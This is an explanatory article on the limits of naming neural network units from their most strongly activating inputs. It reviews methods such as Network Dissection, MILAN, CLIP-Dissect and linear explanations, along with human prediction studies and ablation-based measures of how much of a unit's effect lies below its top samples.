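# Limits of explaining a concept by its most strongly activating samples

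## How is a concept explained by its top samples?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as the name of an object or a prediction of the next word. Each of its layers computes a long list of numbers from the list before it. Training, rather than a programmer, determines what these intermediate numbers represent, and interpretability researchers try to work it out afterwards. One of the field's oldest techniques is to pick one number, search a large collection of inputs for the few that make it highest, and name what they have in common. If the top fifteen photographs all show dogs, the researcher says that this part of the network represents the concept "dog".

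A name based on a concept's top samples is a claim about how part of a network responds to any input, but it is based on only a few of the inputs that activate that part most strongly. How well those inputs support the name depends a good deal on how someone chose them.

### Units and activations

A unit is any part of a network that gives one number per input, called its activation. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit just as broadly, as any scalar function of the network's inputs. In practice, researchers look for concepts in a few kinds of unit, each for different reasons.

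The simplest is the neuron, one entry in a layer's list of numbers. In the convolutional networks that long dominated work on images, a small filter slides over the picture and produces a grid of numbers, one for each position, called the activation map. Researchers usually treat the whole grid as one unit, called a channel, though many papers just call it a "neuron". Experiments gave researchers a reason to look at these units. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) trained a network to tell kinds of places apart, such as bedrooms and art galleries, and found units in its later layers that responded to particular objects, though they had given it no object labels.

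Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) attributes this to superposition, in which a network can encode far more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over a combination of them. A direction, meaning a weighted sum of many neurons, is then a better place to look for a concept than a single neuron. A researcher who already has examples of a concept can find a direction for it by fitting a linear classifier that separates the activations of those examples from those of other samples.

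Without such examples, an algorithm has to find the directions. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023) cuts images into crops, records a layer's activations for each crop in a matrix A, and approximates A by the product of two smaller non-negative matrices, A ≈ UWᵀ. W holds a short list of directions, and U holds the amount of each direction in each crop. Each column of U therefore works as a unit, or factor, and the crops with the largest values in that column suggest what the factor represents. For the class "chain saw", the factors seemed to represent the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

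A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few active components, called features, from a very large set, in the hope that each feature will have a single meaning. Much of the work on language models has moved from neurons to these features, but the way of naming them has hardly changed, and Feldhus and Kopf describe one process for both.

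*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) reviews the evidence that single units represent human concepts and finds it very weak. Sorting inputs by activation cannot by itself settle whether a unit represents a human concept, because some inputs will always rank highest, even if the unit represents nothing that has a name.

### From a dataset to a label

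The researcher first chooses a probe dataset, the collection of inputs to search. Zhou and colleagues (2014) used about 200,000 images, roughly half centred on objects and half on scenes. The researcher then runs the network on every input and records the unit's activation. This requires only forward passes and no further training.

For a channel there is a complication, since each image yields a whole grid and sorting needs one number. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, take the mean of the grid. *Expert identification of visual primitives*, a study of networks that read mammograms, takes the maximum; its full title is *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification* (2018). The choice can change which image comes out on top. Suppose that a channel gives a grid of three rows by three columns, and take two invented images:

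| Invented image | Activation map, row by row | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small bird in an empty sky | 0 0 0 / 0 9 0 / 0 0 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Brick wall filling the frame | 3 3 3 / 3 3 3 / 3 3 3 | 3 | 3 |

Ranking images by the unit's mean activation across the image puts the brick wall first, because the mean favours weak patterns that cover the frame, while ranking by the maximum favours strong responses in one spot and puts the bird first. A researcher who kept only the top image would label the unit "brick texture" or "bird" depending on the ranking, even though its activations are the same. Oikarinen and Weng count the loss of spatial information as the main limitation of their method, and report that it makes simple local patterns harder to detect.

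*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) avoids pooling altogether. It collects a channel's activations at every location in every image and sets a threshold T that 0.5% of them exceed. It then stretches each activation map to the size of its image, marks the area above T, and compares it with outlines of labelled objects, parts, materials and so on. The score is intersection over union, the area that the marked region and the outline share divided by the area that at least one of them covers. The concept with the highest score becomes the label if that score exceeds 0.04. This is a low bar, as Freiesleben points out, so the best match on the list may still be a poor one.

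Most other methods sort the inputs by activation and keep only the top k, a small number of top samples. Zhou and colleagues (2014) showed people 60 images per unit, 0.03% of those searched. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) introduced a method called MILAN in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*. They define a unit's exemplars as all image regions that activate it above a threshold, but that set is too large to handle, so they keep 15 images. They concede that such regions do not completely characterise what the unit does in the network. CLIP-Dissect gives weight to only 100 images, from 0.998 for the first to 0.97 for the hundredth. On the ImageNet validation set, a standard test collection of 50,000 images, this discards 99.8% of the images.

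Oikarinen and Weng have an argument for using only the top samples. They tested several scoring rules on the last layer of an image classifier, where the right label for each unit is the name of its class. A rule that compared activations with concepts over all images found the right name for about 10% of units, averaged over four probe datasets, while the rule that uses only the top 100 images found it for about 77%. They suggest that the first rule probably does worse because it gives too much weight to images that hardly activate the unit. But the two rules also differ in other ways, and units in the last layer are the easiest case, because training pushes each unit's activation up for one class and down for the rest.

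Many researchers crop or mask the chosen samples so that whoever names the concept sees only the part of the picture where the unit was active. Hernandez and colleagues mask with the activation map. Zhou and colleagues (2014) used a slower method. They made about 5,000 copies of each top image, covered a small patch in a different place in each copy, and recorded how much the activation changed. The practice continues. *NeuronEye* (2026) shows each unit's top patches with everything else blacked out, and Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, crop the top 20 images for each unit and sort them into clusters before naming the concept.

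People or a model must then describe the top samples in words. In the 2014 study, crowd workers wrote down the theme of the 60 images and marked those that did not belong. Only about 60% of units in each layer had a theme that fitted more than three quarters of the images, so many units lacked a clear common theme even among their top images. Hernandez and colleagues collected 60,000 human descriptions, three for each of 20,000 units, and trained a model to write new ones. For a set of exemplars E, they search for the description d that maximises log p(d | E) − λ log p(d). The first term favours descriptions that people would give to these images, while the second penalises those they would give to almost any unit, with λ setting the size of the penalty.

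CLIP-Dissect describes a unit by picking the best match from a list of words, such as the 20,000 most common in English. It uses CLIP, a model that scores how well text fits an image, so it needs no human descriptions of units.

Units in a language model are now usually named by another language model, which reads the passages that activate a unit most and proposes what they share. In an example from Feldhus and Kopf, one passage is about childhood memories, one expresses appreciation for science and one describes the rewards of a career, and the label is "Personal experiences or opinions". Image researchers have borrowed the approach by turning pictures into text first. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a language model receives captions of image patches, each with an activation on a scale from 0 to 10, including middling values. *Letting the neural code speak*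 (2026), a study of visual neurons in monkeys, gives its model captions of the 15 images with the highest activations and the 15 with the lowest and asks what distinguishes the two groups, which adds a contrast that top samples alone lack. With either method, a detail that the caption leaves out will probably never reach the label.

### Why researchers use top samples

The main attraction of using top samples is that it saves time and labour. Oikarinen and Weng labelled the units in five layers of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, in just under four minutes. On the same hardware, MILAN took 55 minutes and Network Dissection more than four hours. The saving is even larger when people judge the labels. For one late layer of ResNet-50, which has 2,048 channels, checking one label per channel against all 50,000 validation images would take about 102 million judgements, compared with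 about 123,000 for the top 60 images of each channel. Oikarinen and colleagues give this as one of the main reasons why studies with human raters rarely look beyond strongly activating inputs.

Top samples are also real inputs, such as a photograph of a dog, that the network could receive in use. The main alternative, activation maximisation, adjusts an artificial image until the unit's activation is as high as possible. The resulting images often look unlike anything in nature, and Freiesleben notes that they vary with the starting image and the random seed.

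The probe dataset needs no labels, as long as a person or a model names the concepts afterwards. Network Dissection is the exception because it depends on Broden, a collection with outlines for 1,197 concepts, and cannot find a concept outside that list.

### Three senses of "what the unit means"

The sentence "this unit means dog" can be about which inputs activate the unit strongly. Oikarinen and colleagues want an explanation to approximate the relation between input and activation in terms people can follow. A good explanation would describe which inputs activate the unit strongly and which do not. Top samples bear most directly on this sense of the sentence, but they cover only the upper end of the unit's activation range, which is all the values it takes on the probe dataset.

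Top samples can also leave unclear what in an input causes the activation. Hernandez and colleagues describe a unit that is active on patches of grass near animals but not on grass without animals. Its top samples contain both grass and animals, and a mask would highlight the grass. Those pictures alone don't show that the animal matters, or whether an animal without grass would be enough to activate the unit. Finding out requires comparing images in which one changes and the other stays the same.

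Finally, it can be about what the unit does to the network's output. A unit may respond reliably to dogs while the rest of the network makes little use of it. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) notes that a high activation does not always mean that a unit is useful for a prediction, and proposes choosing samples by relevance instead. Relevance is an estimate, computed by working backwards through the network, of how much the unit contributed to a particular output. One channel can then have a different set of top samples for each class it helps predict. A more direct test is ablation, which means replacing the unit's activation, usually with zero, to see how the output changes.

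Freiesleben holds that a unit represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and also plays the concept's part in the prediction. He cites ablation results in which removing units that seemed meaningful lowered performance on a class by around 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. He takes the small average as evidence against representation in single units. The average could also be small because many units carry similar information, so that removing one does little harm. In one network, up to 37 units matched the concept "airplane". Top samples can't show which explanation is right, because they would look the same in either case.

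### Label fit, hit rate and false-alarm rate

Even for the first sense, "the unit responds to dogs" hides several different quantities. Once a researcher has decided how high an activation must be to count as active, three of them matter most:

- **Label fit**, P(label | active): the share of strongly activating inputs that carry the label.
- **Hit rate**, P(active | label): the share of inputs carrying the label that activate the unit.
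- **False-alarm rate**, P(active | no label): the share of inputs without the label that activate the unit.

Oikarinen and colleagues offer a small example that makes the difference plain. Their probe dataset has six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary unit is active on the dogs and the cat only, so its correct label is "pet". With the false-alarm rates worked out as well, four candidate labels compare as follows:

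| Label | Label fit | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2/3 | 2/2 | 1/4 |
| cat | 1/3 | 1/1 | 2/5 |
| pet | 3/3 | 3/3 | 0/3 |
| animal | 3/3 | 3/6 | undefined: every image shows an animal |

Someone who sees only the three active images cannot choose between "pet" and "animal", since both fit all three. The images of the bear, the monkey and the flamingo distinguish the two concepts, but a display of top samples leaves them out.

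The rates can also come apart in real networks. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, tested labels on images from a web search. One neuron had the label "central reservation", the strip that divides the two sides of a road. It was active on 95.5% of images of central reservations, which sounds like a success until one sees that it was also active on 85.0% of images without one. (Active here means any activation above zero; a stricter threshold brings the false alarms down sharply.)

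The original papers call label fit and hit rate "precision" and "recall", but they differ on which is which. The 2014 study of object detectors uses "precision" for label fit, and Dalal and colleagues use "recall" for hit rate. Oikarinen and colleagues use "recall" for label fit and "precision" for hit rate. Both usages are correct, because the terms depend on what counts as the truth and what counts as the prediction. If the unit is treated as a dog classifier, the label is the truth. If the label is used for simulation, that is, to predict the unit's activation, then the activation is the truth and the two terms swap.

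A more serious error is to confuse the quantities themselves, as Dalal and colleagues do. They find that about 12.4% of images without a buffet activate their "buffet" neuron above a fifth of its maximum. They infer that when the neuron is active at that level, it wrongly detects a buffet in at most about 12.4% of cases. But 12.4% is the false-alarm rate, which is a share of the images without buffets. The share of activations that are wrong is one minus the label fit, and it can be much higher than 12.4% when buffets are rare.

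## How well can people predict a unit's response from its top samples?

If top samples tell people what a unit responds to, people who have studied them should be able to predict how the unit will respond to a new picture. Researchers have tested this since 2020 with methods from psychophysics, a branch of psychology that measures perception through many small, controlled judgements. Participants' average accuracy is usually better than chance, and sometimes much better. It depends largely on which pictures the researchers ask about.

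### Choosing between two new images

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues introduced the task that most later studies have adapted, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). They used GoogLeNet, an early convolutional image classifier, and measured a unit's activation as the mean over a channel. Participants saw nine images that activate the unit strongly on one side of the screen and nine that activate it least on the other. They then had to choose which of two new images in the middle also activates the unit strongly, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

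The researchers included the photographs as a simple baseline for synthetic images from activation maximisation, but the photographs helped people more. In the first experiment, ten people who were familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 units. They were right in 92% of trials with photographs and 82% with synthetic images, and close to chance with no reference images. In a second experiment, with 23 people and 80 units, the figures were 91% and 72%. The 13 people with no expertise in the subject did about as well as the experts. These units were in the middle of the network and had no class names to guide people, so the top photographs do tell people something about them.

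But participants had more help than a display of top samples usually gives. With only one strongly activating image and none of the lowest-activating ones, accuracy was 73% if that image was a photograph and 64% if it was synthetic. Accuracy tended to rise when participants saw more images or also saw the lowest-activating ones, which three people said had been important to their decisions. Borowski and colleagues also admit that they were often surprised when participants found the right image, and that they don't know how participants did it.

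The result holds for other networks, though accuracy is somewhat lower. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran the task on 767 units from nine networks. More than 1,900 crowd workers took part, and at least 63 passed the quality checks for each network and type of reference image. With photographs as the reference images, workers were right about 80% of the time, with little difference between networks.

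There are much larger differences between units. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, wrote a program that does the task in place of a person. It uses a model of how similar two images look to people. For each test image q, it computes

Δ(q) = average similarity to the top images − average similarity to the lowest images.

The program chooses correctly with probability σ(α[Δ(q₊) − Δ(q₋)]), where q₊ is the test image that activates the unit strongly, q₋ is the other test image, σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, and α is a constant fitted to a small part of the human data. Averaged over 20 trials per unit, this probability has a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy, about as high as the noise in the human data allows. The researchers then used the program to find the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested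 units in each of two networks, and tested 236 new participants on them. The predicted average accuracy was 99% for the easiest units and about 60% for the hardest, and the participants' results were close. So an average accuracy of 80% includes some units that people find almost effortless and others for which top samples barely help.

The program only compares pictures, without any hypothesis about what a unit represents. People might also score well by picking the test image that looks more like the top ones, even if they couldn't name what the unit responds to.

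### Getting the answer by elimination

The images that activate a unit least can also reveal the answer. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which these images make it obvious that the unit is not a monkey detector, while the pattern in the top images is hard to put into words. A participant can then reject a picture of a monkey without understanding the unit.

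In a later control experiment, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026, *Capability ≠ Interpretability*) replaced the top images with images from the middle of the unit's ranking, 25,000th out of 50,000, and kept the lowest images. People should learn almost nothing about the unit from the middle images, so accuracy should have been 50%. But 62 people were right in 60.0% of trials on ResNet-50, and 46 people were right in 53.6% on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches.

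With real top images, the 2023 study found accuracies of 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. The top images therefore account for most of the accuracy above chance, but the usual 50% baseline overstates how informative they are. It can also distort comparisons between networks. ViT-B/32 has a lower raw score than ResNet-50 but a larger gain over its new baseline (about 26 points, compared with about 23).

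### Neurons and dictionary-based units

When people predict a neuron's response poorly, the cause may be the neuron rather than the use of top samples. If the neuron is polysemantic, its top images may have no single pattern for people to find. Colin and colleagues recruited 481 people for a 2024 study, revised in 2026, to test whether directions in activation space give people a clearer pattern than neurons do.

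They selected 80 neurons in ResNet-50 and 80 in VGG16, another convolutional network. For each neuron, they took its 300 top images and applied CRAFT, the factorisation method described earlier, to the activations of the neuron's whole layer. This gave a "dictionary" of ten directions, and they kept the one that was most often the strongest on those images. Each participant judged either neurons or these dictionary-based units, in the same two-image task as before.

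In the second and third experiments, the researchers also tried to keep participants from ruling out images by their subject. They chose weakly activating images from the same ImageNet categories as the top images, or from broader categories if there was no exact match. Chance accuracy was again 50%.

| Network | Weak images matched by subject | Participants analysed | Accuracy, neurons | Accuracy, dictionary-based units |
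|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No | 133 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Yes | 130 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | Yes | 129 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People did better with dictionary-based units in all three experiments, and their accuracy on these units rose in deeper layers. The matching was only partly successful, though. The researchers looked through the trials and found that people could apparently still guess some answers from the subject matter.

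Colin and colleagues define interpretability as visual coherence, so their scores measure how well people can recognise a common pattern in the top images and extend it to new ones. A higher score for a direction means that its pattern is easier to see, not that anyone understands the original neuron better. Coherence also isn't enough to show that a unit represents a concept, since even random directions can have coherent top samples.

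### Less extreme test images

In the two-image tasks described so far, the right and wrong answers came from opposite ends of the activation range. Borowski and colleagues paired a test image whose activation ranked between 91st and 110th highest out of 50,000 with one from the lowest 20. They chose such extreme images to measure the best performance people could reach, and warned that results might differ for less extreme ones.

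When each test pairs a strongly activating image with a weakly activating one, participants with a wrong idea about the unit can score as well as those with the right one. Suppose a unit responds strongly to dogs, moderately to foxes and hardly at all to anything else. One participant thinks it responds to dogs, and another thinks it responds to any animal with fur. If the test images are a dog and a bowl of soup, both will choose correctly. A trial with a fox and a rabbit could expose the second participant's mistake, but foxes don't activate the unit strongly enough to be included. The task also gives little information about the false-alarm rate, because participants know that exactly one of the two images is a strong activator and never have to decide whether a single image would activate the unit.

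The 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues included a harder version of the task for two networks, ResNet-50 and a ResNet-50 trained with CLIP. The reference images were as extreme as before, but the strongly activating test images now came from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations. An image at the 99th percentile activates the unit more than 99% of images do, but nearly 13,000 of the about 1.28 million images in ImageNet's training set still rank higher.

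Even this first step caused a "drastic drop" in accuracy, according to Zimmermann and colleagues, who show it in a chart without giving figures. With synthetic reference images, people were close to chance. With photographs, accuracy fell further at the 95th percentile for almost every unit. The size of the drop for each unit had little to do with how well people did in the easy version, so high accuracy on the most extreme samples is a poor guide to how well people understand the unit's response to less extreme ones.

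The harder test could be unfair if a unit's strongest activations formed a separate group with its own kind of image, because reference images from that group would help little with images outside it. Zimmermann and colleagues checked the activations of 15 units and found a single peak that tapers off smoothly, with no separate group at the top, so they expect a unit to behave similarly on both sets of images. This evidence is limited because the 15 units came from GoogLeNet, not from the two networks in the harder test. The subject of the images could also change without disrupting the smooth curve, since images of very different things can produce similar activations. Such a change would be a problem with the explanation rather than with the test, because the explanation is supposed to cover those images too.

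Accuracy may also drop because the two test images are closer together in activation, which could make the difference between them harder to see even for someone with the right idea about the unit. Lower accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people don't understand the unit.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

Recognising which picture a unit prefers is different from knowing what in the picture activates it. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested the latter in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a strongly activating photograph and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different place. The patch lowered the activation as much as possible in one copy and as little as possible in the other. Participants studied nine reference images and predicted which copy would activate the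 unit more, with chance accuracy at 50%.

The study recruited 323 crowd workers and analysed the responses of 50 for each type of reference image. Two of the researchers also did the task to estimate the best that people could do.

| Reference images | Crowd workers | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Top photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Synthetic images | 67% | 69% |
| Both kinds together | 67% | 68% |
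| Top photographs, blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

Top photographs raised the crowd workers' accuracy by only seven points, from 60% to 67%. If workers simply guess when they don't know the answer, they knew it in about a third of trials with the photographs and a fifth with only the test images. Two rules that ignore the unit did nearly as well, at 63% each. One chooses the copy that leaves the main object most visible, and the other chooses the copy whose patch covers the less varied area.

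The contrast with the 92% in the first experiment makes sense, because both test images here are copies of the same photograph. Knowing that the unit responds to dogs doesn't help when both images show the same dog. People need to know whether the head, the fur or the grass matters, and top photographs seem to be much less useful for that. Blurring everything but the most important patch in the reference images didn't help, even though it showed people where to look.

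Some of the difficulty comes from the test itself, because the patch had a fixed size and shape and couldn't always cover exactly the part that mattered. People also tended to do better when the two patches differed more in their effect.

### Pointing and naming

In the most recent of these studies, Colin and colleagues (2026) didn't ask people to choose between two images, so participants couldn't answer by elimination. The researchers tested sparse autoencoder features from six vision transformers and analysed the answers of 377 people. Participants saw nine top images with heatmaps of where the feature was active, along with a synthetic image. Some then clicked on the place in a new image where they expected the feature to be. A click scored 50 if the activation there was average for that image and 100 if it was the strongest. The median score ranged from 71 to 86 across the six networks,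 so people can often find the feature in an image they haven't seen. But the trials used images on which the feature was among the three most important for the network's prediction, so the scores don't show whether people can tell when a feature is absent.

Other participants described the feature in a sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers used CLIP to compare each description with crops of the nine top images. The median similarity was between 0.25 and 0.27 for every network, compared with 0.19 for descriptions paired with images of a different feature. This test is lenient because an overly broad description can still pass.

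People's confidence was also a poor guide to which network's features they understood best. They were most confident, on average, about features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels, with a mean rating of 3.68 out of 5. Yet DINOv2 had the lowest score for clicks, and people agreed least about what its features were. This shows that top samples can leave people confident about a pattern they can't reliably locate or agree on. But six networks are too few to establish a general rule, and in the 2023 study, more confident answers were usually more accurate when people had photographs to work from.

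## How much of a unit's behaviour lies below the top samples?

People get worse at predicting a unit's response as soon as the test images come from below the very top of its activation range. Whether this matters depends partly on how much the unit changes the network's output on inputs that activate it less, and partly on what those inputs show. If a unit's moderately activating images showed dogs just as its top images do, the label "dog" would still fit, even if the unit had a large effect on the output at those lower activations.

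### The share of a channel's effect

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured the effect by ablating every channel of ResNet-50, one at a time, and running the network on ImageNet's validation images. For each image x, they computed the channel's impact:

I(x) = ½ [ΔAcc(x) − ΔL(x)]

ΔAcc(x) is an image's score divided by the number of images that the intact network classifies correctly. The score is 1 if the network classifies the image correctly only with the channel, −1 if it does so only without the channel, and 0 otherwise. ΔL(x) is the change that the channel makes to the loss, divided by the intact network's total loss. The loss is a penalty that grows as the network gives the correct class a lower probability. The impact is positive when the channel helps.

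They then ranked the images by the channel's mean activation and defined Top Impact, the share of the channel's total effect that falls on the top fraction β of the images:

TI(β) = Σ |I(x)| over the top β of images ÷ Σ |I(x)| over all images

If every image mattered equally, TI(β) would equal β. The table gives the averages, and its last column shows the share of the effect divided by the share of the images.

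| Most activating images | Share of effect, first layer | Share of effect, layer 4 | Share of effect, all channels | Effect per image, relative to the average image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.054% | 0.319% | 0.258% | 8.6 |
| Top 0.2% (100) | 0.319% | 2.007% | 1.522% | 7.6 |
| Top 2% (1,000) | 2.743% | 13.59% | 10.22% | 5.1 |
| Top 10% (5,000) | 12.42% | 39.38% | 31.42% | 3.1 |
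| Top 50% (25,000) | 55.23% | 84.55% | 77.46% | 1.5 |

The average channel's effect on an image in its top 0.2% is about 7.6 times its effect on an average image, but these images are so few that they account for only 1.5% of its total effect. MILAN describes a unit from 15 images and CLIP-Dissect from 100, so more than 98% of the effect is on images that neither method uses. The 4,900 images ranked just below the top 100 account for about 30% of the total, and the channel's effect on them still averages three times its effect on an average image.

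Oikarinen and Weng describe a neuron's impact as spread "quite evenly" across all inputs. This is fair for the first layer, where an image in the top 0.2% matters only 1.6 times as much as an average one. It is less accurate for layer 4, where researchers most often look for objects. In that layer, the top tenth of images accounts for 39% of the effect and the bottom half for only 15%.

In the harder version of the two-image task, people's accuracy had already dropped sharply at the 99th percentile. The images above that point account for less than about 10% of the average channel's effect.

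### Small effects that add up

Top Impact adds up absolute changes, so help and harm never cancel out, and many tiny effects could make up most of the total. For example, removing a hypothetical channel might do 1 unit of harm on each of its top 100 images, 0.13 units of harm on each of half the other 49,900 images, and 0.13 units of good on each of the rest. By the absolute measure, the top 100 images carry 1.5% of the effect (100 out of 6,587), almost exactly the same as for the real channels. But the effects on the other images cancel out, so the channel's entire net benefit comes from the top 100.

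The real channels don't follow this pattern, though. In the invented case, the images ranked 101 to 5,000 would account for about 10% of the effect, compared with about 30% in ResNet-50. The real effect shrinks gradually as the activation falls, which noise of the same size on every image can't explain. A rough correction treats the average effect in the bottom half of the ranking as pure noise and subtracts it from every image. The top 100 images then account for 2.6% of what remains, and the top 5,000 for 49%, so the main result still holds. The correction would be too small if the noise grows with activation, which it may well do, because setting a larger activation to zero disturbs the network more.

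Replacing an activation with zero also removes any constant part of it. If a channel has an activation of about 0.5 on most images, training has adjusted the later layers to that value, so setting it to zero can change the output even on images that contain nothing the channel responds to. Replacing the activation with its mean would leave the constant in place, and would probably raise the share of the effect that falls on the top images. Oikarinen and Weng use the mean as a baseline in one of their tests of labels, but not for Top Impact.

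### Explaining the whole range with a weighted sum

Top Impact measures effect without regard to content, so it can't show whether a label based on the top samples also fits the images below them. To find out what a channel responds to across its whole range, Oikarinen and Weng describe it with a weighted sum of concepts, which they call a linear explanation:

s(x) = w₁ P(c₁ | x) + w₂ P(c₂ | x) + …

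Here s(x) is the predicted activation for image x, and P(c | x) is the probability that the image contains concept c. The probabilities come either from human labels or from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP that scores each concept separately, so that one image can contain several. The weights are fitted to the channel's full range of activations, from low to high, on 70% of the images. A search then selects up to ten concepts, adding one only if it raises the correlation between predicted and actual activations by more than 0.02 on a separate set of images. Concepts with larger weights predict higher activations, so the explanation can include a concept that the unit responds to only moderately by giving it a small weight.

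The top images for neuron 136 in layer 4 show snow and skiing, and its linear explanation begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. Oikarinen and Weng divided the neuron's activations into eight equal steps from zero to the maximum and plotted the classes of the images in each step. At lower activations, many of the images showed dogs and similar animals. The existing methods described only the top activations and missed the dogs.

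Oikarinen and Weng take this as evidence of two distinct roles. But the plot shows only the class of each image, so some of the dogs may have been standing in snow. Neuron 140, in the same layer, is a milder case. It responds to birds across most of its activation range, but to different kinds at different levels, so a label that named the kind in its top images would be too narrow.

The researchers used simulation to compare their explanations with those of other methods. A different SigLIP model predicted each channel's activation from the explanation alone, on 10,000 images not used in the fitting. The first score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. For the second, the ablation score, the researchers replaced the network's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the loss changed. A perfect prediction scores 1, and using the channel's mean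 for every image scores 0.

| Explanations of ResNet-50, layer 4 | Correlation | Ablation score |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 0.124 | 0.017 |
| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.014 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.187 | 0.022 |
| Linear explanation, human labels | 0.292 | 0.043 |
| Linear explanation, SigLIP | 0.377 | 0.073 |

Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in activation that an explanation can account for. For CLIP-Dissect, the best of the three older methods, this share is about 3.5%. A label can therefore describe the top 100 images well but give almost no information about how the unit responds to an ordinary image.

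The comparison is not entirely fair to the older methods. A linear explanation of a ResNet-50 channel averages between four and five concepts, whereas the older methods give a single word or phrase. But length can't explain the whole difference. In ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, the SigLIP explanations averaged only 1.8 concepts and still had about twice the correlation of CLIP-Dissect's labels (0.35 compared with 0.17). The fitting procedure also minimises the error in predicted activation, which is close to what the test measures. In addition, the simulator is related to the model used in producing the explanations. With a CLIP model as the simulator, the correlation for ResNet-50 fell from 0.377 to 0.296, still well above CLIP-Dissect's 0.173.

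Even the best explanations leave about 86% of the variation unexplained. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that much of it is unexplained because the neurons may have no simple explanation, although a better simulator or better explanations could account for some of it.

### A separate label for each part of the range

A weighted sum gives one explanation for the whole range of activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) instead divides the range into parts and labels each one. Its main experiments study the last layer of a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, trained to recognise places. They probe it with photographs in which people have outlined and named the contents.

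For each unit, an algorithm sorts the non-zero activations at every location in every image into five clusters, from lowest to highest. It then searches for the formula that best matches each cluster. A formula joins up to three concepts with AND, OR or AND NOT. Its score is the intersection over union between the outlined regions and the locations where the unit's activation falls within the cluster.

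The lowest cluster usually received a label such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey", and the same few labels recurred across many units. La Rosa and colleagues ran the algorithm on untrained networks and got labels of this kind for every cluster. They concluded that the search defaults to these labels when activations are effectively random, and they call activations with such labels unspecialised. The table shows how often unspecialised activations occurred among 128 randomly chosen units in each network. ReLU is a function that turns negative values into zero.

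| Network | Cluster 1 (lowest) | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 | Cluster 4 | Cluster 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, with ReLU | 93% | 37% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| DenseNet-161, without ReLU | 5% | 60% | 95% | 30% | 5% |

In DenseNet-161, activations can be negative, so values near zero fall in the middle cluster, where default labels are most common. An activation therefore seems to be unspecialised because it is close to zero rather than because it ranks low. In ResNet-18, the top three clusters almost always had labels of their own, but existing methods use only the upper part of the highest cluster.

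Many ResNet-18 units showed progressive specialisation, in which lower activations matched general concepts such as "building" or "sky" and higher ones matched more specific objects. The lower activations also tended to surround the object that the higher ones covered. Neuron 455, for instance, responds to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rises. A label based on such a unit's top samples is too narrow, but it is still related to what the unit responds to at lower activations.

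The overlap scores are a misleading measure of how well each cluster is explained. They fall from 0.27 for the cluster with the weakest activations to 0.09 for the one with the strongest, but a default label made up of common colours covers so much of every picture that it overlaps with almost any pattern of activation.

La Rosa and colleagues also masked the activations in one cluster at a time and counted how often the network's prediction changed. It changed in 9.7% of cases for the lowest cluster and in 11.6% to 13.8% for the others, which agrees with the Top Impact result that the lower ranges affect the output. However, masking only the top 0.5% of activations changed 12.9% of predictions, nearly as many as masking the whole highest cluster (13.8%). An effect on predictions also doesn't show that activations have a clear meaning, since masking the lowest cluster changes predictions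 even though 93% of its labels are defaults.

The choice of threshold affects the label even when a researcher wants only one label per unit. La Rosa and colleagues took 100 units and lowered the threshold in steps, from the top 0.5% of activations to the top 50%. As the range widened, colour labels became more common and object labels became rarer. This does not seem to be because a wider range covers more of each picture and so favours large concepts, since outlined colours and objects have similar average areas. Ranges of the same size also gave different kinds of label depending on whether they started from the top or the bottom. The researchers infer that units respond to different concepts at different levels of activation.

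All these labels depend on which concepts people have outlined in the photographs. In a November 2025 follow-up, *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin replaced the human outlines with those of a segmentation model, which can mark any concept a user types in. They kept the five clusters and applied the method to 512 neurons of a ResNet-18. From the lowest cluster to the highest, the new explanations shared 86%, 91%, 82%, 70% and 56% of their labels with those based on human outlines.

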